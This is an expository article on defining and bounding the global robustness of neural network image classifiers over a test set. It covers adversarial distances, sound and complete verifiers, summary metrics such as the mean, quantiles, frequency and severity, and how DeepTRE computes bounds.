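# Global robustness of a neural network over a test dataset: definitions and anytime bounds

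## Robustness at one input and over many

A neural network classifier assigns labels to inputs, such as a digit to a scanned character or a type of sign to a photograph of a road. It is robust to the degree that small changes to the inputs leave those labels the same. Robustness at a single input is usually measured by the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Global robustness extends this idea to many inputs, but it has no standard definition. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists several competing definitions and finds no agreement among them.

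Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, illustrated the practical need for such a measure with a face-recognition login system whose security team has to judge the risk of an attack. Finding the exact value often takes too much computation, so several methods instead produce an interval that is guaranteed to contain it and that narrows the longer they run.

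### Scores, labels and distances

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so a neural network classifier receives it as a list x of 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The classifier computes ten class scores from x, one per digit, and the predicted label, written label(x), is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input close to x that the classifier labels differently.

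How close two inputs are depends on the distance used, and the two most important here are L0 and L∞. The L0 or Hamming distance is the number of components that differ between the inputs. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single component. Brightening all 784 pixels of an image by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 784 and an L∞ distance of 0.01, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both. A network can be robust under one distance and fragile under the other. Ruan, Wu and colleagues, in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, chose L0 on the hypothesis that it approximates physical attacks well, such as a sticker on a street sign, which alter only a small patch of the scene.

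Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers (red, green and blue). In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) count altered pixels, so three altered pixels can mean nine altered numbers. The attack program they used on grey-scale images counts individual numbers, so they left it out of their tests on colour images.

### Safe radius and smallest adversarial distance

A network is locally robust at x for size k if label(x′) = label(x) for every permitted input x′ within distance k of x. Two quantities follow from this, with d standing for the chosen distance:

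- smallest adversarial distance: a(x) = min { d(x, x′) : label(x′) ≠ label(x) }
- safe radius: r(x) = max { k : label(x′) = label(x) whenever d(x, x′) ≤ k }

Suppose that no change to one or two pixels of an image alters its label, but some change to three pixels turns the label from 4 to 9. The smallest adversarial distance a(x) is then 3, and the safe radius r(x) is 2. Because pixel counts are whole numbers, r(x) = a(x) − 1 whenever some change to the image can alter its label.

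For L∞ the difference almost disappears. If the label flips once some pixel has moved by 0.2, every radius below 0.2 is safe and every radius above it is unsafe, so 0.2 is both the upper limit of the safe radii and the lower limit of the unsafe ones. (Strictly, the minimum or the maximum may then not exist, which is why Bastani and colleagues use an infimum.) In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note that a gap reappears in practice because they search over a grid of perturbation sizes. The two figures are therefore at least one grid step apart, and time-outs can widen the gap.

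It is easy to be off by one when measuring robustness in pixels. An earlier version of the DeepTRE paper (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the ball around x as all inputs at a distance strictly less than its radius. Read literally, that makes the maximum safe radius 3 in the example above. The later version changes "less than" to "at most", which gives 2 if radii are whole pixels. In both versions, the algorithm returns t − 1 when a change of t pixels first alters the label. Average robustness figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both averaged the same quantity, since the choice shifts the result by a whole pixel.

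### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one by changing m pixels, then m is an upper bound on a(x). Running the network once on the altered image confirms the result, however the search was done. The bound does not imply that larger changes generally alter the label, although Wang and colleagues write the condition as if every perturbation beyond the bound did so.

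A failed attack gives no bound on robustness. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples from one attack algorithm. This improved the network's robustness as measured by that algorithm, but not by their more accurate measure.

A lower bound on a(x) requires a proof that the label holds for every input within distance k. Such a proof shows that a(x) exceeds k, so it is at least k + 1 when distance is a pixel count. The proof usually uses the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The label holds throughout the region if the margin over every rival stays positive there. Since the true minimum of the margin is hard to find, the program computes a number that provably lies below it. If this bound is positive for every rival, the label holds throughout the region. If it is negative for some rival, either an adversarial example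 exists or the bound is too loose.

A proof of robustness to k pixel changes and an attack that changes m pixels together give k + 1 ≤ a(x) ≤ m, or equivalently k ≤ r(x) ≤ m − 1. Ruan and colleagues describe their lower bound as a number of pixel changes that is still safe and their upper bound as a number that suffices for an attack. On that reading, the two bounds can differ by one even when neither can be improved.

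### Sound, complete and anytime

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe one that can return "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the network is robust at x for a given size. The verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the network is robust.

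Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, but neither is worth much without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but it is not sound. In common usage, a complete verifier has both properties and, given enough time, always either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but when their bounds are loose they count some robust inputs as non-robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes.

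These guarantees come with conditions. Deng and colleagues prove their verifier sound and complete on the assumption that the optimisation solver it calls is too. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers treat the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A proof about the function therefore does not automatically hold for the deployed program. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour once deployed, and these misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the result is little evidence of how far an ordinary network departs from its certificate.

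An anytime method can stop at any moment and still return valid bounds. It keeps the best lower bound l and the best upper bound u found so far, so that after successive steps

l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ l₃ ≤ … ≤ a(x) ≤ … ≤ u₃ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₁.

In an invented example, an MNIST image has a smallest adversarial distance of 4, which the method has to find.

| Step | Proof | Attack | Interval for a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No single pixel alters the label (784 cases) | A change to 9 pixels alters it | 2 to 9 |
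| 2 | No pair does (306,936 cases) | 5 of those 9 changes suffice | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | No triple does (80,007,984 cases) | A different change to 4 pixels suffices | 4 to 4 |

After the second step, we know that the smallest adversarial distance is 3, 4 or 5 and the safe radius is 2, 3 or 4. The third step gives both values exactly. Later steps take longer because, as the table shows, the number of cases grows by a factor of several hundred at each step, and each case covers every value that the chosen pixels can take. Deng and colleagues put the number of five-pixel sets at about 2.4 × 10¹², so a method has to rule out many sets at once to get that far.

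The same two-sided scheme serves when the perturbation size is fixed in advance and the only question is whether the label survives. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, tighten an upper and a lower bound until the gap falls within a set tolerance or the program can stop early. (The "global" in their subtitle refers to a global optimum of that calculation, and has nothing to do with global robustness.)

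### A test set, a distribution or every possible input

In a draft ISO standard quoted by Wang and colleagues, "global" refers only to the entire input space. Researchers use the word more loosely, and what a local result contributes to a claim of global robustness depends heavily on which inputs they mean.

The most modest version of global robustness concerns a finite test set. Ruan and colleagues, who developed the tool DeepTRE, use the expected safe radius, which is the average over the set of each input's smallest adversarial distance. The minimum or a quantile could be used instead. A result for one image does not determine the results for the others, but the set is finite, so each image can be checked in turn. Exact radii for every image determine the robustness of the whole test set, and bounds on the radii give bounds on their average. If the safe radius lies between 2 and 5 for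 one image and is exactly 3 for another, the average lies between 2.5 and 4. Similarly, the fraction of inputs that a sound but incomplete verifier certifies is a lower bound on the fraction that are robust.

Bastani and colleagues define their statistics for the distribution that the test set came from, and use the test set only to estimate them. Even exact distances for 10,000 test images leave a sampling error, because another 10,000 would have given a somewhat different figure. A statement about the distribution therefore needs a probability and the assumption that the images were independent draws from it. The estimate no longer applies if the network later receives inputs of another kind.

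The most demanding version of global robustness covers every possible input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it over a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input component. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, also consider any input, including meaningless noise. Checking a practical number of local neighbourhoods cannot guarantee robustness for all inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give three reasons: the space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover it in practice, robustness in some neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in unseen ones, and each check takes appreciable time. A single local failure, however, refutes a claim about all inputs.

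Such failures are unavoidable if no small change may ever alter a label. If an image labelled 2 is gradually changed into one labelled 3, the label flips somewhere along the way, and two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. Every network that uses at least two labels therefore violates this requirement. To avoid this, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen restrict the requirement to inputs where the top score exceeds the second-highest by at least a set amount. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it further and requires equal labels only when the network is confident about both the original and the altered input. Another proposal in the survey by Wang and colleagues allows the classifier to give no label near the border between labels.

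Some older definitions don't use labels and instead set a limit on how much the scores can change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this misses what users of a classifier care about. The objection seems right, since a small change in scores can still change the predicted class, while a large one may leave it the same.

Verifying robustness over every input is feasible only for smaller networks than local verification can handle, because the verifier must consider pairs of inputs that can both vary, while a local check fixes one input and covers only its surroundings. According to Athavale and colleagues, local tools handle thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for the confidence-based global property reached about 15. Their own verifier handles a single layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50. Bosman and colleagues acknowledge that even local verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art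 networks.

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner object in *VeriFlow* that naive verification over the whole input space also checks inputs that never occur in reality. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that one might prefer to cover only meaningful images, but this would require a formal description of such images, and in general nobody has one.

### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

One convention measures the stability of the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. If the network labels a handwritten 7 as a 1, the smallest adversarial distance is the fewest pixels that must change for the network to give any other label, including 7. A network can therefore score well even if its predictions are wrong, as long as they are hard to change. Bastani and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen all define robustness this way.

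The other convention leaves such inputs out. Bosman and colleagues analyse only correctly classified images, for which both conventions give the same distance. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under any perturbation of a given size. They also note that some definitions of it count an input misclassified before any perturbation as a failure, while others ignore it.

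Whether the average covers all test images or only the correctly classified ones hardly matters for an accurate MNIST network, but it can matter in other cases. Deng and colleagues define robustness by the predicted label and report the number of correctly classified images separately. For one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, that number is 83 out of 100, so an average over all 100 images measures something different from an average over the 83.

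## Mean, minimum or quantile: the 2016 metrics of Bastani and colleagues

A network has a smallest adversarial distance for each image in a test set, so describing its global robustness over 10,000 images means summarizing 10,000 distances. Bastani and colleagues proposed two summary numbers, and other researchers use the mean, the minimum or a quantile. These summaries can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. They also differ in how well they work when a program has bounded some distances but not computed them exactly.

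### Frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues start from what they call pointwise robustness, which is the smallest adversarial distance a(x) under L∞. They then fix a threshold ε, small enough that a change of that size should not affect how a person classifies the image, and disregard adversarial examples further away. For inputs x from the data distribution, the two metrics are:

- adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = Pr[ a(x) ≤ ε ]
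- adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ a(x) | a(x) ≤ ε ]

Frequency is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε, and severity is the mean distance among those inputs. If four images have distances of 5, 15, 30 and 60 and ε is 20, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 10, the mean of 5 and 15. Severity is easy to misread because a lower value means a worse network.

Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important than severity, which they use to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. A network with a low frequency and a low severity figure is usually robust but occasionally fails badly.

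*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) describes "severity" differently, as the expected distance over all inputs, with no threshold. On the four images above, this definition gives 27.5 instead of 10.

### From frequency to quantiles

The frequency at a single ε is one point on a curve. As ε grows, φ(ε) climbs from 0 towards 1, and the whole curve is the cumulative distribution function of the distances. Reading it in the other direction gives the quantiles:

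q(p) = min { ε : φ(ε) ≥ p }

The quantile q(p) is at most ε exactly when φ(ε) ≥ p. If 7% of images have a distance of at most 20, the 5% quantile is at most 20 and the 10% quantile is above 20. The share of images above the threshold is 1 − φ(ε), and the mean distance is the area between the curve of φ and the horizontal line at 1. Every summary discussed here can therefore be computed from the curve. Bastani and colleagues plotted it for their networks, and one reviewer of their paper thought it more informative than the two metrics.

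When the curves of two networks cross, the choice of threshold decides which looks better. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) gives an example. Under L∞ changes of up to 0.3, one network kept 88% accuracy and another, Binary ABS, kept 77%. But Binary ABS did better on median distance, with 0.44 against 0.34. The first network had been trained for changes of exactly 0.3, and a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. The median can also hide differences between networks. A third network had the same median as the first, 0.34, but kept only 64% accuracy at 0.3.

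The same paper prefers the median because it needs no threshold and is less sensitive to outliers. The paper assigns distance 0 to an image that the network already misclassifies and distance ∞ to an image on which every attack failed. A single infinite distance makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attacks succeed on more than half of the images.

### The linear-programming estimate

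Bastani and colleagues needed a(x) for thousands of images to compute their metrics. Their networks consisted largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every class score is a linear function of the pixels. An exact search would have to consider every combination of states, which is intractable. Bastani and colleagues instead fixed each unit in its state at x and searched only the region where every unit keeps that state.

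Within that region, the condition that a given class scores at least as high as all the others is a set of linear inequalities. Finding the nearest input that satisfies them is therefore a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. To save time, the search tries only the class with the second-highest score at x. It also starts with few constraints and adds others only when a provisional solution violates them, which cuts the time per MNIST image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

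The distance found this way is only an upper bound on a(x), because a nearer adversarial example may lie outside the region or belong to a third class. Another reviewer objected that nothing guarantees a minimal perturbation. Since the distances are never underestimated, the estimated frequency is a lower bound on the true frequency.

Bastani and colleagues compared the linear program with an earlier optimisation-based search on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST. They set ε to 20 on the 0–255 intensity scale, or about 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1. They also retrained LeNet on adversarial examples from each search, with these results after two rounds:

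| Network | Frequency, earlier search | Frequency, linear program | Severity, earlier search | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained on the earlier search's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The paper gives severity in "pixels", where one pixel means one step of intensity. One reviewer misread a similar figure as the number of pixels changed.

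A third, simpler attack takes one step in the direction of the signs of the loss gradient, and it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images. The measured frequency for the same network and threshold was thus 0.01%, 1.32% or 7.15%, depending on the search. All three searches can miss adversarial examples, so the highest figure is the closest to the truth.

The table also quantifies the overfitting described earlier. Retraining on the earlier search's examples lowered the frequency by a quarter when measured with that search, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. Retraining on the linear program's examples lowered it by about 30% when measured with the linear program. A reviewer fairly objected that the 30% figure again relies on the same algorithm for training and measurement. However, the frequency also fell by about 15% when measured with the earlier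 search, which played no part in that retraining.

On a larger network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the linear program gave a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of only 2.82 intensity steps. Retraining improved these figures slightly, to 59.6% and 3.88.

Robustness estimates from later attacks still depended on how well each attack searched for adversarial examples. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on three MNIST models at five thresholds, using the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Even the second-best attack gave a robust accuracy that was on average 10.11% above the lowest found by any attack, and 50.4% above it in the worst case.

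### Does "global" have to mean the worst case?

An average guarantees nothing about any particular input, which is one reason to call only the worst case, or at least a low quantile, global robustness. But whether the worst case is more useful than the average depends on which inputs it covers.

Over all possible inputs, the minimum of a(x) is zero for any network under continuous distances such as L∞. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that no classifier with at least two labels and real-valued inputs is robust everywhere, however small ε is. This is because an arbitrarily small change alters the label at the point where it flips, as in the earlier example of the 2 that gradually turns into a 3.

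A similar argument works for pixel counts. If the pixels of one MNIST image are replaced one at a time with those of an image with a different label, the first image turns into the second after at most 784 replacements, so the label must change at one of them. The image just before that replacement has a smallest adversarial distance of 1 and a safe radius of 0. An excellent network and a poor one therefore have the same minimum over all possible inputs, so it cannot be used to compare them.

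Worst-case definitions over all inputs therefore need another condition, such as the confidence threshold of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a label for inputs that the network cannot certify, and requires only that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary labels.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with a classifier with one input. Its training points are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. The learned label changes at about 0.6946, so the five points are roughly 0.695, 0.395, 0.295, 0.005 and 0.305 away from the change. The minimum of these distances is 0.005, the median 0.305 and the mean 0.339. Over all real numbers the minimum is 0, because the point where the label changes is itself a possible input.

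They conclude that verification competitions, which test robustness at points sampled from datasets, must be wrong whenever they report that a network is robust. That is true if the report is meant to cover all inputs, but it does not follow if the report covers only the sampled points. The proof that the label at 0.7 stays the same under every change of up to 0.005 remains correct regardless of how the network behaves at 0.6946.

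Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that a guarantee for a finite set of inputs has little value, since nobody would need a learned classifier if the inputs were known in advance. But a test set is only a sample, which researchers use to compare networks and estimate how they behave on similar inputs. They measure accuracy on test sets for the same reason.

### The worst case over realistic data

Over a data distribution, the minimum is zero only if inputs within δ of a decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels, have positive probability for every δ > 0. If there is a gap between the classes, a network whose boundaries lie inside the gap can have a minimum above zero.

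Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured such gaps in four datasets by finding the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.094 for SVHN (photographed house numbers), 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet. Typical attacks on these datasets use changes of 0.1, 0.031, 0.031 and 0.005 respectively.

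They also proved that if every two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every example correctly and keeps that label under changes smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Suppose x belongs to class y and x′ is less than r away from x. Then x′ is less than r away from class y and more than r away from every other class, because x is at least 2r away from those classes. The nearest class is therefore still y. If the gap of 0.737 held for the whole MNIST distribution, r would be about 0.37.

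The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. For LeNet, at least 7.15% of the MNIST test images had an adversarial example within 0.08, according to the linear program, even though the classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues also point out that their measurements on finite datasets do not establish a gap for the underlying distributions.

Another weakness of worst-case measures is that a few faulty records can determine them, as the SVHN figure shows. Yang and colleagues obtained 0.094 only after removing three of the 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. With both copies included, the gap is zero.

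The minimum over a finite test set is well defined and can be positive. However, adding images can lower it but never raise it, so a minimum over 100 images is not comparable with one over 10,000. The test-set minimum is also only an upper bound on the minimum for the distribution. The mean varies from sample to sample too, but it does not systematically fall as the set grows.

The literature also applies "global" to measures other than the worst case. Wang and colleagues list the mean, the minimum and threshold-based statistics of local radii as measures of global robustness. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define global robustness as a worst case over all inputs, but they still count the dataset-based methods of Bastani and colleagues and of Ruan and colleagues as analyses of global robustness. DeepTRE can therefore legitimately use the mean, provided that nobody presents the result as a worst-case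 guarantee.

The best summary depends on the question. If an attacker of the face-recognition system can pick any enrolled person, the weakest image matters most, so the minimum or a low quantile is appropriate. If the attacker receives a random image and can change it by at most ε, φ(ε) is the chance that an adversarial example is within reach. The mean multiplied by the number of images is the total change needed to alter every label once.

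### Two networks with the same mean

Two networks can have the same mean distance even if their distances on individual images differ widely. In an invented example, networks A and B classify the same ten images, and the distances are pixel counts. The distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 27 for A and 5 on every image for B, so both means are 5.

| Summary | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
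| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 5 |
| Median | 2.5 | 5 |
| Share with distance at most 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Share with distance at most 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Share with distance at most 5 | 90% | 100% |

(The median of A is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values, 2 and 3, as is usual. The formula for q(p) above would give 2.)

The means are equal only because one image contributes 27 of network A's total of 50. The other nine average about 2.6. Changing four pixels is enough to alter the label of eight of A's images and none of B's. The last row reverses the ranking because changing a fifth pixel can alter the labels of all of B's images, while A's one very robust image keeps its label.

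The minimum also loses information. A network with one image at distance 1 and nine at distance 30 has the same minimum as A, although its mean is 27.1 and most of its images are far harder to attack.

Real distances can also be skewed. Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for 11 of 12 MNIST networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, whose long tail of large values pulls its mean above its median. An overall average can also hide a less robust class. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between classes in most cases when they tested MNIST classifiers.

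Averaging the reciprocals of the distances gives the most weight to weak inputs, those with small distances. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) does this for classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them. It calls each reciprocal an attackability score and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. In the invented example, the average score is about 0.47 for network A and 0.20 for B, which is the correct order because A has more weak images. The paper also reports the median, interquartile range and 95th percentile of the scores. Since a high score means a short distance, the 95th percentile corresponds to the 5% quantile of the distances.

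### Combining bounds for individual images

In practice a program often has only an interval for each image, with a proof supplying the lower end and an attack the upper. Suppose that the smallest adversarial distance aᵢ of image i satisfies lᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of n images. Let S be any summary that never falls when one distance rises and the others stay the same. Then

S(l₁, …, lₙ) ≤ S(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ S(u₁, …, uₙ).

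Replacing l₁ with a₁ in the list of lower bounds raises the first entry or leaves it unchanged, so S does not fall. The same holds for replacing each remaining lower bound lᵢ, in turn, with the true distance aᵢ, which proves the left-hand inequality. Replacing each aᵢ with uᵢ in the same way proves the right-hand one.

The mean, the minimum and the share of images above a threshold all meet the condition. Every quantile does too, because raising a distance can only lower the curve φ or leave it unchanged, so the curve reaches a given share at the same ε or a larger one. But the frequency falls or stays the same when a distance rises, so the upper ends uᵢ give a lower bound on it and the lower ends lᵢ give an upper bound.

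The rule also extends the anytime property from single images to the whole test set. When more computation raises some lᵢ or lowers some uᵢ, the bounds on S tighten or stay the same.

Uncertainty about one image affects some summaries more than others. Suppose that the first nine distances of network A are exact, but a program has shown only that the last lies between 5 and 27. The mean then lies between 2.8 and 5.0. The median is exactly 2.5 and the minimum exactly 1, because no value in the interval would change them.

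Now suppose that nine of network B's distances are exactly 5 and the last lies between 1 and 5. The mean lies between 4.6 and 5.0 and the median is exactly 5, but the minimum could be anything from 1 to 5.

The choice of metric determines which images a program needs to keep working on. For the minimum, it can ignore every image whose lower bound is at least as large as the smallest upper bound found so far. For the share above a threshold, only images whose bounds lie on either side of the threshold need more work. For the mean, every unfinished image matters, because the gap between the bounds on the mean is the average width of the intervals.

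Severity does not meet the condition, because raising a distance past ε removes it from the average. Suppose ε is 20, one image has a distance of exactly 10, and another has a distance between 18 and 22. If the second distance is 18, the severity is 14. If it is 22, only the first image counts and the severity is 10, so the lower end of the interval gives the higher severity. These two results also do not bound the severity, since a true distance of 20 would give 15.

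The LeNet results show the same weakness. The linear program found more than five times as many vulnerable images as the earlier search, yet the severity figure rose from 11.9 to 12.4, which on its own would suggest milder failures. Retraining on the linear program's examples then reduced the frequency from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the severity figure worsened, falling from 12.4 to 11.7.

A reviewer noticed that the conditional average could misrank networks and proposed counting every distance above ε as zero while still dividing by the total number of images. This does not solve the problem, because an image whose distance rises from 10 to 25 would then contribute 0 instead of 10. Counting every distance above ε as ε does solve it, since min(a(x), ε) never falls when a(x) rises. The resulting capped mean follows directly from the two published metrics:

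E[ min(a(x), ε) ] = φ(ε) · μ(ε) + (1 − φ(ε)) · ε

For the original LeNet, this robustness figure is 19.9 with the earlier search and 19.5 with the linear program, so the linear program, which found more vulnerable images, now also gives the lower figure. Retraining on the linear program's own examples raises the figure measured with the linear program from 19.46 to 19.58.

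## DeepTRE: computing lower and upper bounds for a whole test set

DeepTRE computes lower and upper bounds on the mean smallest adversarial distance over a test set, counted in pixels. Ruan and colleagues released it in 2018 as L0-TRE and renamed it in 2019; TRE stands for tensor-based robustness evaluation. The program tries changes to every single pixel in the first round, then to every pair of pixels, then to every triple, and the bounds get closer together after each round.

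### A mean of minima

Ruan and colleagues define robustness over a test set as an optimisation problem. Given images x₁, …, xₙ, the task is to find altered images x₁′, …, xₙ′ that all have different labels from the originals and are as close to them as possible on average:

R = min (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′), subject to label(xᵢ′) ≠ label(xᵢ) for every i

Here d is the L0 distance. This looks like one large problem, but no constraint links one image to another, so it splits into n separate problems. Each distance d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) is at least a(xᵢ), the smallest adversarial distance of that image, so the average cannot fall below the mean of the a(xᵢ). Choosing the nearest adversarial example for every image reaches that mean exactly. Therefore

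R = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ).

If three images have distances of 1, 3 and 8, changing all three labels requires altering at least 12 pixels in total, and R is 4.

The formula for R and its description in words differ by one pixel. Ruan and colleagues describe R as the average of the safe radii, which is 3 in this example. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020), a doctoral thesis by the DeepTRE paper's second author, removes the mismatch by defining the maximum safe radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bounds below are for R as defined by the formula.

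An upper bound on global robustness requires every image to change its label, a constraint that is easy to overlook. Gao, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks on High-speed Rail Operating Environment Recognition*, ran a modified DeepTRE on a network that recognises weather and lighting in railway footage. They found adversarial examples for 1,792 of 6,000 test images, with 579 changed pixels on average, and reported 579 as an upper bound on global robustness. But this average, much like Bastani and colleagues' severity measure, covers only the successful attacks. For the 4,208 images that resisted the attack, the only available upper bound is the full 50,176 pixels of the image, which brings the upper bound on R to about 35,000.

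### Worst case for each image, average over the set

In the 2019 version, Ruan and colleagues also write that global robustness "aims to capture the worst case local robustness" among a set of inputs. Read on its own, this sentence describes the minimum over the images, which is 1 in the example with distances 1, 3 and 8. However, both versions formally define the measure as an expectation, which gives 4. The introduction to the 2018 version doesn't include the sentence.

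R averages the worst cases of the individual images, giving each image equal weight. The worst case for an image x is the attack that changes its label by altering the fewest pixels, and a(x) is the number of pixels that attack alters.

In the example, the mean distance is 4, but changing one pixel is enough to alter the first image's label. The mean is therefore not a perturbation size that every input can withstand, although Ruan and colleagues describe global robustness as the size of the perturbation that the system can withstand for a set of inputs. Wu is more careful and writes that the measure "does not guarantee a dataset" and serves more as an empirical indication. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise defines it as an expectation over a test set.

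The word "expectation" is slightly ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from a distribution, and Wu treats the average as an approximation to the expectation over that distribution. But DeepTRE's bounds apply only to the average over the images it processed and include no margin for sampling error.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, object that DeepTRE's definition differs from common ones, and they doubt whether others will adopt it. The usual definition, as they give it, requires that for every pair of inputs in a region that are at most ε apart under L∞, the network's scores for each label differ by less than δ. That property either holds or fails, and it covers inputs that nobody has collected, whereas R is a number that describes a finite dataset. The definitions do differ, but DeepTRE is not alone in averaging over a sample, since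 the score that Levy and colleagues propose is itself an average of local scores over sampled images of one class.

### Searching every set of t pixels

Each round of DeepTRE uses a fixed number of pixels t, starting with t = 1. For every set of t pixels in the image, the program varies those pixels and leaves the others unchanged. Ruan and colleagues call the collection of images from each set a subspace.

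A pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, so the program tries only a grid of values. A tolerance of 0.25 gives four values per pixel, so 4ᵗ altered images per subspace. In Wu's example of a black pixel with a tolerance of 0.1, the program tries the ten values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The search misses any change that alters the label only at values between the grid points. Covering those values too requires a limit on how fast the scores can change, and DeepTRE's proofs rely on such a limit.

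Let c(x) be the score that the network gives to the original label. For each subspace, the program finds the altered image x′ with the lowest score for that label and records the drop:

sensitivity = c(x) − min c(x′)

It then ranks all subspaces by this drop, largest first. The ranking serves for both bounds.

### Raising the lower bound

DeepTRE checks the label of the top-ranked altered image. If the label is unchanged, DeepTRE infers that no change to t pixels can alter it, so a(x) is at least t + 1. If the label has changed, a(x) is exactly t, because the previous rounds ruled out every smaller number of pixels. DeepTRE then leaves x out of later rounds.

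This step can fail when there are more than two labels, because the change that lowers the original label's score the most may not be the one that lets another label overtake it. In a hypothetical example, the most damaging change in one subspace leaves the original label with a score of 0.40 and two other labels with 0.30 each, so the label stays the same. In a second subspace, the original label keeps 0.45 but another label reaches 0.55, so the label changes. DeepTRE ranks the first subspace higher, checks only that one, and wrongly raises the lower bound.

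This cannot happen with two labels whose scores add up to 1, because the lowest score for one label occurs where the other's is highest. With more labels, ranking by the smallest margin over any other label would avoid the problem. Wu also allows the score to be the network's raw output before it is converted into a probability. Raw outputs do not add up to a fixed total, so the problem can then occur even with two labels.

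### Lowering the upper bound

For the upper bound, DeepTRE combines changes from several subspaces. It starts from the original image and adds the changes one at a time, in ranked order, until the label changes. The number of pixels that differ from the original is an upper bound on a(x). This bound is valid even if the ranking is wrong.

As an invented example, take an image that a two-label network classifies as a 4 with a score of 0.90. The label becomes 9 once the score falls below 0.5. In the first round, the most damaging single change is to pixel A, which lowers the score to 0.72. Pixels B, C and D follow, with scores of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80 when changed alone. No single pixel alters the label, so a(x) is at least 2. The program now accumulates the changes:

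| Changed pixels | Score for label 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 4 |
| A | 0.72 | 4 |
| A, B | 0.66 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.47 | 9 |

This gives an upper bound of 4. The individual drops add up to 0.57, which would have lowered the score to 0.33, but here the effects of the pixels overlap.

Because of such overlaps, some of the accumulated changes may be unnecessary, and DeepTRE tries to remove them. Ruan and colleagues formulate this as another optimisation problem, similar to the original. Gao and colleagues describe a simpler procedure in the program code. It goes through the ranking again, restores the pixels of one subspace at a time to their original values, and undoes any restoration that makes the network label the image correctly again.

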